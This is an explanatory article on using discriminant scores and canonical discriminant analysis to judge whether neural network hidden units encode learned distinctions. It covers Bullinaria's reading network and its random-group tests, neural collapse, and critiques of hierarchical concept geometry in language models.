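# Discriminant scores on hidden-unit activations as evidence of learned structure

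## What is a discriminant score on hidden units?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a written word, into an output, such as its pronunciation, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Each hidden unit takes a numerical value for a given input, and the list of those values across one layer is the input's activation vector. A layer of 300 hidden units gives 300 numbers per word, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in 300-dimensional space, so a thousand words form a cloud of a thousand points.

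The points in the cloud have no labels, so researchers assign them. In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria took a network that had learned to read English words aloud and sorted its points for the letter "i" by vowel sound, with the long vowel of "pint" in one group and the short vowel of "hit" in the other. Such an assignment of points to groups is called a grouping. A discriminant score measures how far apart the groups lie relative to how widely the points spread. A high score can suggest that the network has learned the distinction, but does not prove it.

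Researchers still reason this way about large language models. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a discriminant score at every layer for pairs of prompts, one of which gives the model a reason to decline to answer. The score peaks at 2.65 in layer 21 when the reason is a harmful request, and at 1.15 in layer 23 when it is a made-up name. The paper interprets larger values as clearer separation. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) tracks a similar score for short versus long time horizons. It concludes that linear separability increases in the models' early-to-middle layers and then partly declines.

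### Scatter within and between groups

With a single hidden unit, each point is one number. If three words with one vowel give the values 1, 2 and 3, and three words with the other vowel give 5, 6 and 7, the group means are 2 and 6, and the overall mean is 4.

The within-group scatter W is the sum of the squared distances of every point from its own group's mean. Each group contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so W = 4. The between-group scatter B is the sum of the squared distances of each group mean from the overall mean, counted once per member. Each group contributes 3 × 4 = 12, so B = 24. The total scatter S is the sum of the squared distances of every point from the overall mean, so S = 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 28. S always equals W + B because deviations from a group's mean sum to zero within the group, so the cross-terms cancel.

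The discriminant score B/S is then 24/28, or 0.857, so about 86% of the variance lies between the groups. The score is 0 when the group means coincide and 1 when every point equals its group's mean. Many authors prefer B/W, which here is 6 and has no upper limit.

With p hidden units, each scatter becomes a p × p matrix. Write x_i for the activation vector of point i, m_g for the mean of group g, n_g for the group's size and m for the overall mean:

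W = Σ_g Σ_(i in g) (x_i − m_g)(x_i − m_g)ᵀ

B = Σ_g n_g (m_g − m)(m_g − m)ᵀ

S = Σ_i (x_i − m)(x_i − m)ᵀ = W + B

The diagonal entries are the sums of squares for single units, and the other entries measure how pairs of units vary together. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Ghojogh, Karray and Crowley, 2019) notes that some authors leave the weight n_g out of B. The equation S = W + B holds only when B includes this weight.

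### Finding the best direction

Getting one score from the three matrices requires picking a direction v, a list of p weights that turns each point into a single number, the weighted sum of its activations. The scatters along v are vᵀWv, vᵀBv and vᵀSv, and the score along v is vᵀBv / vᵀSv.

The score depends heavily on the choice of v. In an example with two hidden units and eight points, one group sits at (2, 1), (4, 2), (6, 4) and (8, 7), and the other at the mirror images (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 6) and (7, 8). Either unit alone gives B/S = 0.10. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives 1, 2, 2, 1 for one group and −1, −2, −2, −1 for the other, so B = 18, W = 2 and B/S = 0.90. SAS Institute's *The CANDISC Procedure* (2018), a manual for statistical software, explains that when variables correlate strongly within groups, a combination of them can show substantial group differences even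 if no single variable does.

Canonical discriminant analysis (CDA) finds the direction with the largest score. Doubling v leaves the ratio unchanged, so one can fix vᵀSv = 1 and maximise vᵀBv alone. Setting the derivative of vᵀBv − λ(vᵀSv − 1) to zero gives Bv = λSv, or

S⁻¹Bv = λv.

So v must be an eigenvector of S⁻¹B, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying Bv = λSv by vᵀ shows that the stretching factor λ is the score along v. The largest eigenvalue is therefore the highest possible B/S, and its eigenvector is the direction that achieves it. Ghojogh and colleagues derive a similar equation for B/W, while *Roweis Discriminant Analysis* (2019) notes that some articles use the version with total scatter. Both versions give the same directions, because substituting W + B for S turns the equation into Bv = [λ/(1 − λ)]Wv without changing v.

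The algebra is compact but not very intuitive. The SAS Institute manual gives an equivalent recipe that is easier to picture:

1. Stretch and squeeze the space until the within-group scatter is the same in every direction.
2. Compute the group means in the new space.
3. Find the directions along which those means vary most, weighting each mean by the size of its group.
4. Translate the directions back into the original space.

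In the eight-point example, the within-group scatter is 81 along the diagonal, where both units rise together, and 1 across it. Rescaling the data to make these equal stretches distances across the diagonal ninefold relative to distances along it, so the small gap between the group means becomes large.

CDA yields at most G − 1 useful directions for G groups, or p if that is smaller. The deviations of the group means from the overall mean, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so B has rank at most G − 1. Two groups therefore give a single direction, proportional to W⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). With more groups, each direction has its own eigenvalue, and B/S here means the largest.

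In an early use of CDA on hidden units, Wiles and Ollila's *Intersecting regions* (1992) trained a network with 20 hidden units to reproduce 100 simple scenes of coloured shapes. It ran CDA on the activations twice, once with the scenes in ten groups by colour and once in ten groups by shape. Each run produced ten distinct clusters, but the two runs gave different pictures of the same activations because the result depends on how the researcher groups the scenes.

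Principal component analysis (PCA), the more familiar way to reduce the dimension of data, doesn't use labels. It finds the directions of greatest total variance, which are the eigenvectors of S alone. Ghojogh and colleagues show data where PCA and CDA pick the same direction, data where they pick perpendicular ones, and cases in between. For the eight points, the directions are perpendicular. The first principal component runs along the diagonal and carries 89% of the variance, but the group means coincide on it, so B/S there is zero. CDA picks the direction with the remaining 11%.

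CDA uses the group labels to search every direction for the one that best separates the groups, so its score is a fitted measure. PCA doesn't use the labels, so a gap between groups on a PCA plot doesn't come from such a search. The comparison therefore doesn't simply favor CDA.

### One score under several names

Papers report discriminant scores in different units, which makes them look less alike than they are. For two groups, the common scores along the best direction all convert into one another. With r for B/S:

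| Score | In terms of r | {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7} | The eight points |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/S | r | 0.857 | 0.90 |
| B/W | r/(1 − r) | 6 | 9 |
| Wilks's lambda | 1 − r | 0.143 | 0.10 |
| R² of the label regressed on the activations | r | 0.857 | 0.90 |

*Multivariate methods* defines Wilks's lambda, a standard test statistic, as the ratio of determinants |W| / |B + W|. Small values mean strong separation. With two groups, the directions can be chosen so that only one has between-group scatter, and lambda reduces to W/S along that direction, where S = B + W.

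The link to regression goes back to Ronald Fisher, who introduced discriminant analysis in 1936. In *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (1938), he gave each member of one group the number, or label, N₂/(N₁ + N₂) and each member of the other −N₁/(N₁ + N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the group sizes, then predicted the label from the measurements by ordinary regression. The regression coefficients give the discriminant direction. B/S is therefore the share of the variance in the label that a linear formula can recover from the activations. Fisher's example used four measurements on fifty flowers from each of two iris species, and his ratio of sums of squares, 26.335, corresponds to a B/S of 0.963.

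Regression also connects discriminant scores to probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from activation vectors. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses linear probes and slightly more flexible ones to look for word identity and inflection in language models. Probe studies usually report accuracy rather than a share of variance, but a linear probe fitted by least squares to separate two groups has the same direction as CDA.

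Some scores with the same name do not belong in the table. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) defines its "Fisher discriminant ratio" as tr(B)/tr(W), which sums the scatter over all units without a search for the best direction. For the eight points, that ratio is 9/82, or 0.11, while B/W along the best direction is 9. Two papers could therefore report Fisher ratios that differ by a factor of 82 for identical data.

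### High scores and linear separability

Two groups of points are linearly separable when a flat boundary can put all of one group on one side and all of the other group on the other. The boundary is a cutoff in one dimension, a line in two, and a hyperplane in more. Linear separability and a high discriminant score can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

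A cutoff at zero correctly separates the groups {−16, −1, −1, −1, −1} and {1, 1, 1, 1, 16}. But B = 160 and W = 360, so B/S is only 0.31, because one distant point in each group inflates the within-group scatter.

Now suppose each group has a hundred points. In one group, 99 points are at 0 and one is at 10. In the other, 99 are at 10 and one is at 0. B/S is 0.96, but no cutoff can separate the groups, because each has a point at the same position as most of the other group's points. B/S averages over all the points, so two strays barely lower it. Separability requires every point to be on the correct side of the cutoff, so even one stray can destroy it.

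The direction with the highest B/S can fail to separate two classes that are linearly separable. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, gives an example with twenty points in two dimensions in its section *Separating Hyperplanes*. Infinitely many lines separate the two classes, but the discriminant line puts one point on the wrong side. The perceptron algorithm, which adjusts a boundary until it misclassifies no points, finds a separating line from each of two random starts.

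Recent work on language models sometimes conflates discriminant scores with linear separability. *From Execution to Education* (2026) places the "peak linear separability" of easier and harder instructions at the layer where a Fisher ratio reaches about 0.03. If that ratio is B/W, only about 3% of the variance along the measured direction lies between the groups. If it is a trace ratio, it is almost no guide to separability, since the eight points score just 0.11 on that measure even though a line separates them perfectly. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) distinguishes the two more carefully. Its score divides the distance between two group means by the overall spread within the groups, and the paper states that this score need not rise and fall with linear separability when activations spread more widely in some directions than in others, as they do in language models.

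### Four claims a high score might support

Suppose a researcher reports B/S = 0.9 for long against short vowels. This score describes only one set of points, one set of labels and one direction. The researcher will usually want to make a broader claim, and there are at least four different ones they could make.

- **The groups differ by more than chance would produce.** A fitted measure can score high on very little. Abdi (2022), in *Predictive Discriminant Analysis*, works through six faces, three female and three male, with four measurements each. The analysis classifies all six correctly, and B/S comes to more than 0.9999. On four new faces it is right half the time, which is what a coin would manage.

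- **The named property is what separates the groups.** In English spelling a final "e" often lengthens the vowel before it, so words with a long "i" end in "e" more often than words with a short one. A direction that sorts the points by vowel sound may really be sorting them by last letter.

- **Training produced the separation.** A network with random weights also sends different inputs to different points. Words with long and short vowels differ in spelling before the network has learned anything, and some of that difference may carry through to the hidden units.

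- **The network uses the separation to produce its output.** Wiles and Ollila found that their hidden units also separated scenes with zero, one and two objects, although the output units only had to represent individual features. A smaller network, with 8 hidden units, did not show this separation by number. They suggested that the spare dimensions of the larger network had room for variation that its task did not require. Bullinaria warns more generally that discriminant analysis can easily return directions that have little to do with what the network puts out.

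## Why would training make groups separable?

The last step of most classifiers is linear. Each output unit computes a weighted sum of the hidden activations, and the network picks the group with the largest output. If it classifies every training example from two groups correctly, the difference between those groups' outputs is positive for every example in one group and negative for every example in the other. That difference is also a weighted sum of hidden activations, so a flat boundary separates the groups in the last hidden layer. Bullinaria's reading network pronounces all 2998 of its training words correctly, so a flat boundary must separate long "i" from short "i" in its hidden layer.

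*Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to networks that still make mistakes. According to its theorem, a weight update raises training accuracy if and only if it makes the hidden layer more linearly separable, provided that the new output weights are optimal. The "only if" half also seems to require that the old output weights were optimal, since otherwise accuracy could rise just because the output weights improved.

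This argument is about which side of a boundary the points fall on. B/S also depends on how tightly each group clusters, which training affects for a different reason.

### Output error as a discriminant score

*The optimised internal representation of multilayer classifier networks performs nonlinear discriminant analysis* (Webb and Lowe, 1990) connected training to the discriminant score itself. The result covers networks with linear outputs, which pass on the weighted sums unchanged, trained to minimise squared error, the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets. Bishop's *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition* (1995) gives a derivation that needs only ordinary least squares.

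The targets are numbers that encode the groups. In the usual coding, each group has its own output unit, with a target of 1 for members of the group and 0 for all other points. Write t_i for the targets of point i, A for the matrix of output weights and b for the output biases, the constants added to each sum. The squared error is

E = Σ_i |Aᵀx_i + b − t_i|²

1. Hold the hidden layer fixed and choose the best biases. These make the average output equal the average target, so the means drop out. If X has the rows x_i − m, and T has the targets minus their mean as its rows, E is now the sum of the squared entries of XA − T.
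2. Choose the best output weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXA = XᵀT. Since XᵀX is the total scatter S, A = S⁻¹XᵀT.
3. Put these weights back into the error, with tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

E = tr(TᵀT) − tr(S⁻¹B*), where B* = XᵀTTᵀX

The first term depends only on the labels. Changes to the hidden layer can therefore lower the error only by raising tr(S⁻¹B*).

With the usual coding, column g of XᵀT is n_g(m_g − m), which gives

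B* = Σ_g n_g² (m_g − m)(m_g − m)ᵀ

This is the between-group scatter B with n_g² in place of n_g. Apart from that weighting, training maximises the sum of the CDA eigenvalues.

For two groups, the weighting only multiplies B by a constant. With a single output whose target is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the smallest possible error is

E = (n₁n₂/n)(1 − B/S)

where B/S is the score along the best direction. The groups {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7} have B/S = 0.857, so the error is 1.5 × 0.143 = 0.214. If training squeezes them to {1.9, 2, 2.1} and {5.9, 6, 6.1}, B/S rises to 0.998 and the error falls to 0.0025. Doubling every activation would change neither number, because the output weight can halve to compensate.

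With three or more groups, the squared weights favour large groups. If a group of 100 and a group of 10 lie equally far from the overall mean, the larger one counts ten times as much in B and a hundred times as much in B*. Separating a common sound therefore improves the training objective more than separating a rare one. Different targets can correct this imbalance. *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis on Fisher Networks* (Wu, Shen and van den Hengel, 2016) sets the target for members of group g to √(n/n_g) instead of 1. Substituting this target into the formula for B* gives exactly n times B, so groups are again weighted by their size rather than its square.

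In parallel work published in 1988 and 1991, Gallinari and colleagues showed that when all of a network's units are linear, minimising squared error maximises the ratio of the determinant of the hidden units' between-group covariance to the determinant of their total covariance. Bishop treats this as a special case of Webb and Lowe's result.

The derivation assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the weights together. This may not matter much in practice. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) cites measurements by Han and colleagues in which practical networks were trained on squared error, and their error stayed close to what it would have been with optimal output weights. A bigger limitation is that the theorem describes the goal of training, and training can stall before reaching it.

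The theorem also restricts only the directions that the outputs depend on. Once B/S reaches 1 along a single direction, the two-group error is zero, no matter how widely the points spread in other directions.

### What spare hidden units keep

Researchers often compute discriminant scores for properties that were never training targets, such as whether a prompt to a language model concerns a short or a long time horizon. Webb and Lowe's theorem does not directly cover such properties, but the experiments by Wiles and Ollila show how they can still end up separated.

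Each scene had two locations, and each location was either empty or held one of nine objects (three shapes in three colours), so there were 10 × 10 = 100 possible scenes. The 20-unit network that learned to reproduce them had 12 inputs and 12 outputs, the number needed for one unit per colour and one per shape at each location.

The ten colour groups covered every possible combination: no object, one object in any of three colours, two objects of the same colour, and two objects of different colours. The groups varied widely in size, with one scene in the empty group and 18 in each group that paired two different colours.

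On a plot of two CDA directions, the ten clusters fell into four overlapping regions, one for each colour and one for "no colour". Scenes with a red and a blue object lay where the red and blue regions overlapped. Grouping by shape produced similar regions for triangles, circles and squares. Wiles and Ollila saw the overlaps as an efficient way to represent combinations. A background that could be blue or green would double the number of scenes, but the hidden layer would need only two more regions.

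Wiles and Ollila had not expected the network to separate inputs by number of objects. They reasoned that if spare dimensions explained this separation, it would disappear in a smaller network, where the distinctions needed for the task would use the available dimensions. It did disappear in a network with 8 hidden units.

Arithmetic supports their reading. If the inputs follow the coding above, each object switches on exactly one shape unit, so the number of objects is the sum of the six shape inputs. Any hidden layer that holds a full linear copy of the input also holds this sum. At each location the three shape units and the three colour units have the same total, so the inputs vary in ten independent directions rather than twelve. A full linear copy therefore needs at least ten hidden units, which means it fits in a layer of twenty but not in a layer of eight.

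But this also makes the separation weaker evidence of learning, because the larger network may have passed the count along from the input without learning anything about number. Wiles and Ollila published plots rather than scores and did not compare their groups with random ones.

### Why the groups may stay spread out

Bullinaria accepts that training clusters the hidden activations, citing both Webb and Lowe and Gallinari and colleagues, but argues that the clusters need not be compact. Each output of his reading network passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid, a nonlinear, S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 5 already gives 0.993, so raising it to 30 adds less than 0.007. Once a point is well past the boundary, moving it further hardly changes the error.

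Suppose the sums are 5, 10 and 30 for one group and −5, −10 and −30 for the other. With sigmoid outputs, the total squared error is below 0.0001, so training has almost nothing left to correct, but B/S is only 0.66. With a linear output, the error on the same points would be at least 0.51. Bullinaria found something similar in the reading network. The long and short vowels separate clearly along the direction defined by the network's output weights, but B/S is 0.72 because each group is so spread out.

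The choice of loss affects how soon the pressure on the points fades. With squared error, the training signal at a sigmoid output is the error multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is close to zero at both ends. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Bishop shows that the slope cancels with this loss, so the signal is the error alone. At a sum of 5, the cross-entropy signal is about 150 times as strong as the squared-error signal. At a sum of 30, both are negligible, so cross-entropy alone does not obviously pull distant points back towards their group.

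Wu and colleagues also object that cross-entropy puts no direct constraint on the hidden layer. They trained networks to recognise the same person in images from different cameras, and replaced the usual loss with one that directly rewards high discriminant scores. On one benchmark, this raised the share of correct first guesses from 58.8% to 63.7% for the same basic network. Making the groups compact can evidently help, and ordinary training probably doesn't do it fully.

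### Neural collapse

Groups become compact in some networks if training goes on long enough. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after they made essentially no errors on their training images. The loss was still above zero, so training continued to change the weights. In the last hidden layer, the points of each class moved toward the class mean until the spread within classes became negligible. The paper calls this neural collapse.

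The class means also become equally far from the overall mean, with the same angle between every pair. This angle is as wide as possible (about 96 degrees for ten classes). The output weights line up with the means, so the classifier comes to pick the class with the nearest mean.

To track the collapse, Papyan and colleagues computed tr(WB⁺)/G, where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. For two groups, this is half of W/B along the line between the group means. CDA finds a direction that separates the groups at least as well as that line, so its B/S must approach 1 as tr(WB⁺)/G approaches zero. With more groups, all G − 1 CDA eigenvalues approach 1.

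The evidence comes from 480 trained models, covering three network designs and seven image datasets. Each dataset had classes of equal size. The networks trained with cross-entropy loss for 300 or 350 passes through the data, with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The measurements of collapse within classes used the training images.

These conditions explain most of the apparent conflict with Bullinaria. A network can classify every training word correctly while its groups are still widely spread, and collapse continues well after it does so. His reading network had reached perfect accuracy, but its B/S of 0.72 along the output direction shows that it had not collapsed.

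Networks trained on squared error can also collapse. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) cites experiments in which they did so in fewer passes through the training data than networks trained on cross-entropy.

Much of the theory uses simplified models, described in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), that treat the last-layer activations as free variables, as if training could place each point anywhere. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* proves that within-class variability in such a model falls steadily to zero if the output weights are kept at their least-squares optimum, as Webb and Lowe kept them.

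More recent proofs deal with actual networks. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that, in networks ending in at least two linear layers, the spread within classes vanishes if the training error is low and the linear layers are roughly balanced, meaning that consecutive weight matrices have similar strength. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that any setting of a three-layer network's weights with a small loss and a small gradient is close to collapse. They also show that collapse and a vanishing error on new data occur together when the classes are already well separated in the data.

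That last condition matters because collapse on training points need not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that training points collapse in many realistic settings, but test points do not. Its example is an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It concludes that collapse mainly concerns optimisation rather than generalisation.

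Papyan and colleagues are more optimistic, since test accuracy usually improved during the collapse. But the median gain was only about 0.35 percentage points, and one network's accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish collapse from generalisation. Its geometric measure of the outputs still tracked generalisation in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty designed to suppress collapse.

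So we should expect a score near 1 on a fully trained classifier's training points for the classes it trained on. Such a score confirms that training worked, but adds little to what the training accuracy already showed.

### Separation in earlier layers

Researchers often compute scores at every layer, but Webb and Lowe's theorem and most work on collapse concern the last one. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* gives one theoretical reason to expect a gradual change across layers. In its model, within-class variability falls from layer to layer if training adds layers one at a time and optimises each in turn.

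Measurements only partly support this account. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) found that within-class variability falls roughly linearly with depth in the early layers and then levels off. The angles between class means keep widening in the deeper layers, so the geometry continues to change after the groups stop shrinking. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, were an exception because their within-class variability did not fall significantly during training. A flat score across layers or over time is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped learning or never started.

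### Networks trained on random labels

Webb and Lowe's derivation does not depend on what the labels mean. The targets enter only as the matrix T, and the derivation still holds if the labels are shuffled. The models with free activations do not include the inputs, so they predict the same collapse for meaningful and meaningless classes of the same size.

Fitting labels can perfectly separate groups that match no real category, and can remove a separation that was present in the input. Suppose the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the arbitrary labels a, b, a, b. On the input itself, B/S is 0.2 for these labels and 0.8 for the more natural split into low and high numbers. Three hidden units then compute x − 1, x − 2 and x − 3, replacing any negative result with zero, and a unit in the next layer adds the first, subtracts twice the second and adds twice the third. Its values for the four inputs are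 0, 1, 0 and 1, so B/S is now 1 for the arbitrary labels and 0 for the split into low and high numbers.

Large networks can fit arbitrary labels too. *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?* (2020) shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 once, before training. The dataset has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so each shuffled class contains about 500 images from every original class. A 20-layer network fitted the training data well. To the extent that it did, its last hidden layer had to separate ten groups whose images had nothing in common except a label. This separation would not carry over to new images, because no network can predict a randomly assigned label out of ten more than 10% of the time on average.

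The earlier layers may also give a clue. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on several image datasets after corrupting some of the labels. It measured the depth at which assigning each point to the nearest class mean begins to reproduce the labels, and found that this depth tends to increase with the share of corrupted labels. Arbitrary groups apparently take more layers to separate than real ones. This is a tendency across networks, so it doesn't provide a test for a single score.

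The best evidence that the reading network did more than memorise is that it pronounced 98.8% of 166 invented words correctly. It could not have done this by storing an arbitrary label for each training word, so the result supports the claim that it learned general rules of pronunciation. The result doesn't show that every high score on its hidden units reflects one of those rules, since an analyst can also draw random groups after training, and the weights never adjusted to those groups.

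## What happens when the groups are drawn at random?

A method that detects only learned structure should find almost no separation between random groups. Bullinaria tried random groups on his reading network, and discriminant analysis separated them too.

### The reading network

The network is a modified version of NETtalk, a 1987 system by Sejnowski and Rosenberg that learned to turn English text into speech sounds. A word slides through a window 13 letters wide, and the network gives the sound of the middle letter, using the letters on either side as context. Each position in the window has 26 input units, one per letter, which makes 338 inputs. These feed 300 hidden units, which feed two sets of 38 output units. Each set has one unit per speech sound. Most letters make one sound and use only the first set, but the "x" in "box" makes two sounds and uses both sets, and the "e" in "cake"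 is silent and uses neither.

In the original NETtalk, someone had to line up letters with sounds by hand before training. Bullinaria's version computes the error for every possible alignment of a word and trains on the one that already has the smallest. Training gradually settles on the regular alignments, even from random starting weights. The 2998 training words all have one syllable and average 4.25 letters. Each letter gives one activation vector, so the training data give 12,744 vectors.

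The task needs only about 30 hidden units. Bullinaria used ten times as many because he wanted to simulate acquired dyslexia, in which brain damage impairs reading. For that, the network had to lose its abilities gradually as he damaged it, so no single unit could matter much.

This made the hidden layer hard to inspect. The first three principal components accounted for only 24% of the variance. When Bullinaria clustered words by the distance between their activation vectors, "pint" was grouped with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", although the network pronounced all four correctly. CDA looked more promising because he could specify the distinction he wanted to see, which was long versus short "i".

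### From 160 points to 511

Bullinaria first ran CDA on 160 points and got a B/S of 1.0000. He then assigned the same points to two groups at random and got 1.0000 again. With fewer points than hidden units, CDA has enough weights to fit almost any labels.

Next he used all the training points for the two sounds, 239 long and 272 short. The true groups now scored 0.98, and the random groups, which overlapped in many places, scored 0.61. A score of 0.61 is still high for random labels, and someone who saw it alone might take it for a learned distinction.

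Bullinaria also tested the direction that scored 0.98 on words and non-words from outside the training data, and it failed to sort them properly even when the network did. He gives no error rate, so it is hard to say how badly it failed. But the network clearly distinguished the two sounds in new words in some way that the CDA direction did not capture.

### More points and a larger overlap

More points, especially near the border between the groups, should give a better estimate of the direction. Bullinaria generated 14,766 words and non-words from a template: one of 58 opening consonant clusters, then "i", "ia", "ie" or "y", then one of 58 closing clusters, with or without a final "e". Non-words have no dictionary pronunciation, so Bullinaria presumably grouped them by the network's own output.

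B/S fell to 0.83, and the groups overlapped. Along the CDA direction, the short-vowel points ran from −0.38 to −0.15 and the long-vowel points from −0.46 to −0.23. The overlap contained 3828 short-vowel points and 2454 long-vowel points, or 43% of the total.

A cutoff somewhere in the shared stretch would still put most of these points on the correct side. If the groups were equal in size and followed bell curves with the same spread, a B/S of 0.83 would leave about 1.4% of the points, or roughly 200, on the wrong side. Exceptions to the spelling rules, such as "give" and "pint", were prominent among the problem cases.

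### Adjusting the direction until every point fits

Since the direction with the highest B/S can miss a possible separation, Bullinaria took it as a starting point and adjusted it:

1. Compute each point's projection, which is the weighted sum of its activations.
2. Find the points on the wrong side.
3. If a point's projection is too low, add a small multiple of its activation vector to the direction. If it is too high, subtract one.
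4. Repeat until no point is on the wrong side.

Suppose the direction is (−1, 1) and the point (2, 1) should have a positive projection. The point's projection is −2 + 1 = −1. Adding half of the point to the direction gives (0, 1.5), and the projection becomes 1.5. Each step also changes the projections of the other points, so the procedure takes small steps over many rounds. It works much like the perceptron algorithm.

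The adjusted direction classified all 14,766 points correctly, with B/S = 0.73. The score had to fall from CDA's maximum, but the separation improved.

Bullinaria was still not satisfied. If the direction reflected how the network works, points near the border should be the ones with borderline outputs, but distance from the border correlated very poorly with how borderline the outputs were.

He then ran the same procedure on random groups, and it also separated them perfectly, with B/S = 0.49. The true groups had overlapped even though their B/S was higher, at 0.83.

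His two accounts describe these points differently. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) says they were training points. The 1997 chapter mentions only "the set of data points", just after discussing the 14,766, so a reader could easily assume it means the larger set.

The numbers support the 1994 version. For random groupings of 14,766 points in 300 dimensions, even the best direction scores about 0.02 on average, for reasons the next section explains, so a score of 0.49 is practically impossible. With the 511 training points, CDA reached 0.61 on random groups, so a separating direction that scores 0.49 is possible. The study therefore shows that 300 hidden units can perfectly separate 511 points into random groups, but not that they can do so with 14,766.

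### A network with 30 hidden units

The 1997 chapter adds a comparison with a network of 30 hidden units, close to the minimum for the task. CDA on the true groups gave B/S = 0.75 with some overlap, and the adjustment again separated them, with B/S = 0.69. But Bullinaria could not find a direction that separated the random groups.

He attributes the difference to spare capacity. About 270 of the larger network's units are not strictly necessary, and he argues that the procedure can exploit the noise they add. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the smaller network has fewer units in total as well as fewer spare ones. Every hidden unit gives the analyst one more weight to tune, whether or not the network needs it, so a network that needed all 300 might well produce the same false positives.

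Bullinaria concludes that standard CDA does not reliably show how a network operates, and that adjusting the direction to separate the groups can also mislead. He considers both problems especially likely in networks with many spare units. For the reading network, he preferred the directions given by its output weights. More generally, he recommends trying to separate the same activations into random groups, which gives some estimate of how far to trust the result for the real groups.

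This is good advice and takes almost no effort to follow, but he tested only one distinction in one network of each size. He reports a single random score per condition and doesn't indicate how much it would vary from one shuffle to the next. He also doesn't say how far above the random score a true score should be.

Comparing against random groups also addresses only one of the possible problems. On the 511 training points, the true groups scored much higher than the random ones, but the direction still failed on new words.

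### Random concepts in a language model

Thirty years later, a similar dispute arose over large language models. The last layer of such a model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing the final activation vector with a stored vector called the token's unembedding. Unembeddings are output weights rather than activations, but an analyst can group them and look for separating directions in the same way. Gemma-2B, a small open model, has about 256,000 unembeddings, each with 2048 numbers.

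Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for 957 concepts in Gemma-2B. The concepts came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy in which, for example, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. The method has three steps:

1. Shift and rescale all the unembeddings so that their mean is zero and their variance is the same in every direction. This is called whitening.
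2. For each concept, find the direction C⁻¹m, where m is the mean of the concept's words and C is their covariance. Along this direction the words lie far from zero but close together.
3. Make the vector as long as the average projection of the concept's words onto that direction.

The second step is a variant of CDA's two-group direction, W⁻¹(m₁ − m₂). It uses only the concept's own scatter, and the second mean is that of the whole vocabulary, which whitening has set to zero. A concept could qualify with as few as 50 words in the vocabulary, far fewer than the 2048 dimensions, so C has no ordinary inverse and the method needs a corrected estimate of C. Bullinaria's first test was similar, with more hidden units than points.

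The vector for "animal" was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and the same relation held across the hierarchy. Categories at the same level, such as mammal, bird and fish, formed the corners of a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron. The paper presents both patterns as signs that the model's geometry reflects the hierarchy of meanings.

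In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the analysis on meaningless categories, using the original code and settings. They asked ChatGPT for five lists of about a hundred unrelated words each. An earlier post about the same test, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, shows one list, which begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and simplices, and so did the real animal categories after the team replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

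### Why nonsense gives the same shapes

The simplices are the easier pattern to explain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2048 dimensions this almost never happens, so almost any small set of categories will form a simplex.

The right angles take a little arithmetic. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* uses a made-up vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". With the scaling from step 3, the vector for a concept is the average of its tokens, so blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a. Then

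blegg · lant = 1/3

blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0

The right angle appears even though the categories mean nothing. It depends only on the tokens being perpendicular and the smaller category being inside the larger one. (The original example adds the tokens instead of averaging them, which gives −2 in the last line, but Park and colleagues' definition requires the average.)

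Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But random directions in 2048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02, where 0 would be a right angle. Golechha and colleagues conclude that both patterns are trivial consequences of whitening and high dimension.

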